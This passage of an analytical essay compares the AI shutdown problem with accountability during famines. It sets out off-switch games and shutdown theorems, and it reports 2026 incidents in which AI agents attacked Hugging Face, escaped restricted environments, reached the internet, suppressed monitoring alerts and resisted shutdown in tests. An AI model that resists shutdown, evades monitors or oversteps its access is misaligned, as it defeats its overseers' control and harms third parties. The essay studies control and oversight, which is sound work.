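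The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident in its plan. With the same two outcomes of +10 and −20:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure accepts correction only from someone who is wrong less than one time in fifty, and one that is completely sure accepts it only from someone who is never wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns about people's wishes from what they tell it. If the person can make mistakes, the robot keeps its off switch only if it remains uncertain.

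Assuming a constant error rate is harsh, because people make fewer mistakes when a great deal is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into their model of a fallible person. For example, an overseer who wrongly stops the good plan 27 per cent of the time might approve the disastrous one only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, and the robot leaves the switch alone.

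Overseers can also err in ways that leave the robot willing to defer but make the switch useless. If they approve every plan because they cannot tell good from bad, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but the overseers never use it to stop a bad plan. Overseers therefore need to be informed enough to recognise a bad plan, and the AI has to expect that they will.

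The game also allows a charitable reading of Mao's behaviour at Lushan. A leader who is sure of his plan and thinks his critics are usually wrong will overrule them even if he cares only about the people's welfare. Mao had self-interested motives too, since he saw Peng as a threat to his position, but the arithmetic shows that good intentions alone would not have made him listen.

MIRI's researchers object that an AI will eventually stop being uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences but has badly misunderstood them. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. It might ask about the colour, but it would see no useful information in a protest against the paperclips themselves. The off-switch game protects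 people only if the AI is uncertain about the thing it has got wrong.

### Theorems about the shutdown button

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked more generally whether an agent could pursue its goals competently and still shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. He proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent will interfere with the button if it prefers what it expects when the button is pressed to what it expects when it isn't, or the reverse.

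Suppose an agent expects a result worth 100 if it stays on and 60 if it shuts down. If there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button, the agent expects 80 on average. If it can reduce that chance to one in ten, it expects 96, so it has a reason to interfere. If shutdown were worth more, it would press the button itself. Only an agent that values the two outcomes equally has no reason to interfere, and a competent agent will rarely value two different outcomes exactly equally.

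Another of Thornley's theorems shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it is willing to give up now to control the button. This conflicts with Thompson's argument that a patient superintelligence would be safer because it would tax people instead of robbing them. Designers who made an AI patient for that reason might also make it harder to switch off.

Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of extinction. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that this leaves out the request to shut down. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to.

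A request to stop is also evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose the agent above estimates a 0.1 per cent chance that continuing will cause a disaster worth −10,000. Continuing is then worth about 90, still more than the 60 from shutting down. If an urgent request to stop raises that estimate to 10 per cent, continuing is worth −910, and shutting down becomes the better option. Thorstad adds that an agent with any respect for people's wishes would mind disobeying a direct order.

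This reply works for an agent that thinks the disaster is bad and trusts the person who warns it. People who fear AI doubt that an advanced AI would think the disaster is bad. Thorstad agrees that the dispute depends on this point, but argues that people who fear AI have yet to defend their assumption. Trust can also fail. Peng was a senior colleague with no obvious reason to invent the problem, but Mao treated his letter of warning as evidence about Peng's loyalty rather than about the harvest.

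Other formal arguments count the goals an agent might have. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent in a situation that its training did not cover, and treat every goal that fits its training as equally likely. For any goal that favours shutting down, there is a matching one, with two rewards swapped, that favours carrying on if the agent is patient enough. Since there are many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most possible goals favour carrying on. Thorstad objects that training still guides behaviour in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it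 will do with its actual values.

These criticisms weaken the claim that nearly any capable AI would resist shutdown, but they don't show that the AI systems companies build will accept it. In tests, several leading models have resisted shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions removed most or all of the resistance.

A remedy based on Thornley's work also has a drawback. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they would have no reason to delay a shutdown. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could extend the game by moving onto a button. They learned to collect coins well within whatever time they had, but were about equally likely to extend the game or not. If the short game offered one coin and the long game a thousand, an ordinary agent would extend the game and collect a thousand,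 while these agents would average about five hundred. Thorstad thinks this loss may be too large if the danger is smaller than people fear. For an AI that ran a country's food supply, though, many people would accept some loss of performance in exchange for a reliable off switch.

### The pauses of 2026

In practice, developers can still stop their systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Peng lost his job for raising concerns, but OpenAI halted the release of a new model,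 GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

The September pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found weaknesses in OpenAI's software that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and says it found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research separately found a flaw that agents could have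 used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic followed on 30 November. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after it finishes training any such model, it will not use the model for research that makes later ones more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company can check either the original training date or the new one. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing of 26 October, before it sold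 shares to the public. The newsletter argues that the company did postpone something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn.

These pauses show that companies can stop a training run or hold back a model, and that they sometimes will even when it hurts them. The companies acted within days or weeks, whereas Mao took well over a year after the first reports of hunger. But stopping was comparatively easy for the companies. They owned the computers, so a model's preferences hardly mattered, and no customers depended on an unreleased model.

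Stopping becomes harder once people rely on what they need to stop. When China's communal kitchens closed in 1961, families who no longer had their own grain or cooking pots needed rations and private plots to live on. A country that let AI systems run its power grid or distribute its food would likewise need another way to do those jobs before it could safely switch the systems off. The July incident also suggests that agents able to break into other companies' computers might one day copy themselves there, and their developer could not pause copies it did not control.

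Competition also makes developers reluctant to stop. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. The delays of 2026 were short enough for developers to tolerate. A company that found a fault it could not fix in six weeks would face a much harder choice, and so far none has publicly faced it.

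### If there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares, has long argued that people must get a superintelligence right at the first critical attempt, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to this view on 30 November when he wrote that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond our control. OpenAI warned in a statement the same day that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. It said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of the future.

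A mistake is final only if the AI pursues a goal incompatible with what people need and can defeat every attempt to stop it, including attempts by other AI systems. People must also have missed the fault while the system was weak enough to correct. If any of these conditions fails, people get another chance. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the last condition and is mixed. Developers discovered serious misbehaviour in systems they could still switch off, as people who expect gradual progress would hope. But Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

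Experience with weaker systems helps only if stronger ones fail in similar ways. An AI that cannot win a struggle with its developers has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could win. The first system able to win would face a situation that no earlier test had covered. This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's claim, and it does not depend on a sudden jump in capability. But Thorstad's criticism also applies to this argument, because training shapes behaviour in new situations, and a system that has learned to comply with shutdown requests may keep complying once it no longer has to.

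The claim can also be true of some mistakes and not others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world makes ten serious mistakes with advanced AI, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being impossible to undo. The chance that all ten can be undone is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. Someone who had seen the first nine corrected might conclude that mistakes are always correctable, but the tenth would still have a 5 per cent chance of being impossible to undo. For the same reason, humanity's recovery from the famines is weak evidence that mistakes are always correctable.

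How long to wait before the first critical attempt is now a practical dispute. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. On this view, making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, longer than the United States' lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one,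 and to resume slowly if the negotiations fail.

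## Accountability to people outside the chain of command

The AI companies that paused training in 2026 decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again. Mao's government had similar freedom during China's famine, because only members of the party he led had formal power to overrule him. Voters, journalists and judges outside the party could not force him to act. The economist Amartya Sen thinks this lack of outside accountability is why the famine lasted so long.

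In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) claims that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. In *Insurance Against Famine*, Sen (1998) lists the kinds of society that have had such famines, from ancient kingdoms and tribal communities to colonies, one-party states and modern technocratic dictatorships.

### Information and incentive

Sen's explanation combines two mechanisms, information and incentive. Reporters and opposition politicians find hungry people and publicise their condition, so the government hears of shortages that its own officials may be hiding. The government also has a reason to act, because it expects to lose the next election if it lets voters starve. Either mechanism can exist without the other. A dictator may know exactly who is hungry and have no reason to help, and an elected government may want to help but find out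 too late.

Mao told the Beijing conference of January 1962 that without democracy, the leadership could not know what was happening below it. Sen, who has often quoted this speech, points out that it treats democracy only as a source of information and leaves out the incentive it gives leaders to prevent famine. China lacked both, but the lack of incentive probably did more harm in 1960, when the leaders knew that people were starving and kept exporting grain.

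Sen writes that in China, disastrous policies went uncorrected for three years and nearly 30 million people died, because no opposition party or newspaper could challenge the policies. He contrasts this with India, which had a weaker economy in many ways but no famine on that scale after independence in 1947. Famines mainly kill people who have no money for food, so a government can prevent most of the deaths by paying those people to work. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, public works employed nearly five million people at their peak.

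India's last great famine was in Bengal in 1943, four years before independence, and killed between two and three million people. Sen later calculated that Bengal had only slightly less food than usual, but wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. The British authorities censored the press and never officially declared a famine. A declaration would have obliged them to provide relief. In August *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of starving people, and in October it attacked the government's figures. Serious relief began only afterwards. According to a book extract in ThePrint, Sen thought that public criticism and pressure in parliament would have forced officials to think differently.

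Mark Tauger, who doubts the official figures for the Soviet harvest, also disputes Sen's account of Bengal. He argues from the records of rice research stations that a plant disease destroyed much more of the crop than Sen allowed. If he is right, Bengal was short of food and not only of wages. But this would weaken Sen's political argument only slightly, because a government that had to answer to Bengalis would have had a reason to import rice.

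The Irish famine of the 1840s shows that a free press is not enough to prevent famine when the government lacks a political incentive to act. Newspapers described the famine in detail, and Irish members sat in the parliament in London, but most of the people who were starving could not vote, and the government's survival did not depend on them. The case does not contradict Sen's thesis that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, because he classes Ireland with India as a country under alien rule.

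### India's ordinary hunger

Sen does not claim that democracy feeds people well. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze compared India's death rate of 12 per thousand with China's of 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year. India therefore lost more people every eight years through its higher normal death rate than China had lost in the famine.

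Those deaths had many causes besides hunger, and crude death rates also depend on how old a population is, but the comparison still shows a limit to Sen's mechanisms. Journalists can photograph a famine, and voters can blame a minister for it. A child's death from diarrhoea after years of poor food rarely makes the news, and no particular decision caused it. Indian governments therefore had a strong incentive to prevent famine but a weak one to prevent a much larger number of deaths.

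### Cases against the thesis

Critics have found several possible famines in democracies. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that Sen relies partly on assumptions about what motivates governments, and tests his thesis against the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar. Grain output there fell by roughly 40 per cent. The ruling party lost the state election in February 1967, and the new government officially declared a famine in April. The old government had an incentive to avoid blame, but a government can try to do that by denying a famine as well as by preventing one. Official figures put starvation deaths in the low thousands, and large shipments of American wheat helped limit them.

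The works programme in Maharashtra was only partly successful. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that about 130,000 more people than usual died during the drought there. Malawi had an elected government and independent newspapers in 2002, when hunger killed between several hundred and 3,000 people. Officials had sold the country's grain reserve and did not declare an emergency until February of that year.

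Sudan is a harder case for Sen. It had an elected parliament and a fairly free press from 1986 to 1989, yet in 1988 famine killed perhaps 250,000 people, most of them southerners displaced by civil war. The government in Khartoum was fighting a southern rebel army. It did not need the displaced southerners' votes and even had a military reason to let them go hungry. Elections give a government a reason to protect the people who can remove it, but may leave others unprotected.

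Defenders can reply that a country in civil war is not a functioning democracy, or that a few thousand deaths are not a substantial famine. But they risk deciding what counts as a democracy by whether people starved. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) treats a difficult case, Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe, as a democracy in the sense that matters for Sen's thesis, on the grounds that Mugabe could not go on ruling against the people's wishes. It also argues that even the country's harassed newspapers would have reported a famine. Three years later, Mugabe lost the first round of a presidential election and stayed in power through violence.

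India's record also has other possible explanations. Colonial India had gone about 35 years without a major famine before 1943, and the economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that the arrival of railways greatly weakened the link between poor rains and famine deaths. Luck may have helped too. If a poor country had a 2 per cent chance of famine each year, it would have about a 36 per cent chance of going fifty years without one.

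### What the statistics show

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems because they compare many places and treat accountability as a matter of degree. A 2002 study by Burgess and Timothy Besley covered 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in government food distribution, compared with about 2.3 per cent in a state at the 75th percentile. Governments also responded more where they faced more electoral pressure. All these states belonged to one democracy, so differences between political systems cannot explain the result, but states with more newspaper readers may have differed in other ways.

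In a 2009 comparison of countries, Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argued that doing nothing about a famine can be politically rational even for a democratic government, particularly when few of its people are at risk. They found that famines kill people in democracies too, but fewer than in autocracies. Michael Ross studied ordinary deprivation rather than famine, and found in 2006 that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. This fits Drèze and Sen's comparison of India and China.

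Sen's absolute claim therefore holds only if "democracy" is defined strictly or "substantial" generously. The more moderate claim, that governments are less likely to let people starve if those people can expose and remove them, is well supported. It is also enough for the comparison with AI, since nobody expects accountability to prevent every disaster.

### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James Scott approached the subject from the side of the planners. In *Seeing Like a State*, published in 1998, he argued that the worst disasters of state planning combine four conditions:

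1. The state simplifies society and nature into something that officials can record and manage, such as standard plots and quotas. Scott calls this legibility.
2. Its leaders have a "high-modernist" ideology, by which he means great confidence that science and planning can redesign human life.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to impose the design by force.
4. Civil society (the associations, churches, newspapers and other bodies outside the state) is too weak to resist.

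All four were present in China and the Soviet Union. Scott thought the first two were common in peaceful countries, where people who disliked a plan could usually get officials to change it. Like Sen, he therefore blamed the worst outcomes on the absence of anyone who could reject a plan.

One criticism of Scott is that legibility also saves lives. Maharashtra could not have paid millions of workers without lists of names, and a government that does not record food prices may miss the start of a famine. In 1959 the Chinese state arguably had too little legibility, since it did not know the size of the harvest. Scott accepted that governments need simplified records for good purposes as well as bad ones. If so, the first condition does little to distinguish disasters from successes, and the last two explain most of the difference. Scott also chose his cases because they had failed, so they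 cannot show how often the four conditions lead to disaster.

AI companies meet the first two conditions fairly well, because they rely on benchmark scores and are confident in technology. But they cannot coerce the public, and in the United States they face courts and a free press.

### Whom accountability can reach

Elections, lawsuits and bad publicity affect people who want to keep their office, money or reputation. An AI system has none of these to lose, though its developers could train it to behave as if it did. A court could take all of a company's profits, but this would change the model's behaviour only if it led the staff to change the model.

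Public accountability therefore works only if the public can influence the developer and the developer can correct the system. Applied to AI, Sen's argument covers only the developer's incentive. Sen can call famines easy to prevent because Indian ministers who wanted to stop one knew how to do it and had officials who would carry out the work. AI developers under the same pressure might not know how to make a very capable system safe. Pressure could still make them spend more on safety, delay a release or shut a system down, but these measures are useful only while the system can't prevent them.

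The timing also differs, because Indian ministers feared the election that would follow a famine, and there would be no election after human extinction. Even in a smaller catastrophe, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $500 billion, but the company's is only $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade it to spend more than $10 billion on removing the risk. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check what a company is doing before it causes harm.

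Accountability can also improve the objective. Sen argues that people work out what they need partly by discussing it in public. If it had been safe, villagers in 1958 could have told the planners that the steel target left out the harvest. An AI company's users and critics may also notice something that the designers forgot. This protection requires designers who are willing to listen and able to change the objective, but it doesn't require the AI to fear a penalty.

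Rulers who use AI are a different problem, because it might free them from the pressures that Sen describes. An elected leader who refuses to leave office needs soldiers and police to obey, and a ruler with an encompassing interest in what people produce has some reason to keep them alive. If machines did both the enforcing and the producing, people would have much less power over their rulers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, and adds that an American monopoly on it could empower dictators inside the United States. A ruler with such machines might be able to find every hungry household but would have no reason to feed them.

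A race to build AI first can weaken accountability. Rendall and colleagues expect it to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. They also note that opponents of regulation already cite the danger of falling behind competitors.

### Audits, lawsuits and embedded evaluators

The strongest audit requirement so far is in an Illinois law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York because developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits do not begin until 2028. The audits apply to developers that build the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

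SB 315 does fairly well on information. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must publish redacted audit reports, protect employees who raise safety concerns, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incentive is weaker. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the audits, those maximums are about 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. The audit checks compliance with the law, so a company could pass it while building something dangerous that the law does not forbid.

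Before the bill's final passage, the Illinois General Assembly published a version that defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If the signed law uses the same definition, it would exclude harm spread across thousands of small incidents, which is a blind spot like the one in Indian politics.

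The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, so the public can quote it if a company breaks it but cannot enforce it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders may see, investigate and publish.

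Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give them access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are not yet any standards for access or reporting, or a settled system of funding.

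The main dispute was over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's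 other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the lowest level of access need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but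 concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to staff. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

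Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Peng's dismissal made Chinese officials similarly afraid, though they faced far greater personal risk.

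These evaluators can all reveal information, but none can compel a company to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. An unfavourable report could still frighten customers and investors, or prompt a legislature or prosecutor to intervene.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the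 Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

| Arrangement | Does it bring news out? | Does anyone have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, through incident reports and, from 2028, redacted audits | Yes, but the fines are small |
| White House accord | Only what companies and their chosen auditors release | No |
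| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Partly, within limits on access and publication | No |
| California's lawsuit | Yes, if evidence comes out in court | Yes, if the state wins |

The lawsuit depends partly on information that OpenAI chose to release. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents inside it had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Disclosure led to action, as Sen would hope, but other AI companies may see the lawsuit as a reason to disclose less. A company that can choose what to publish has the same temptation to hide bad news as Mao's officials had. Compulsory reporting, such as Illinois will require, reduces the temptation only if the penalty for hiding an incident is worse than the consequences of admitting it. A $1 million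 fine might do little to deter a company that fears a lawsuit on California's scale.
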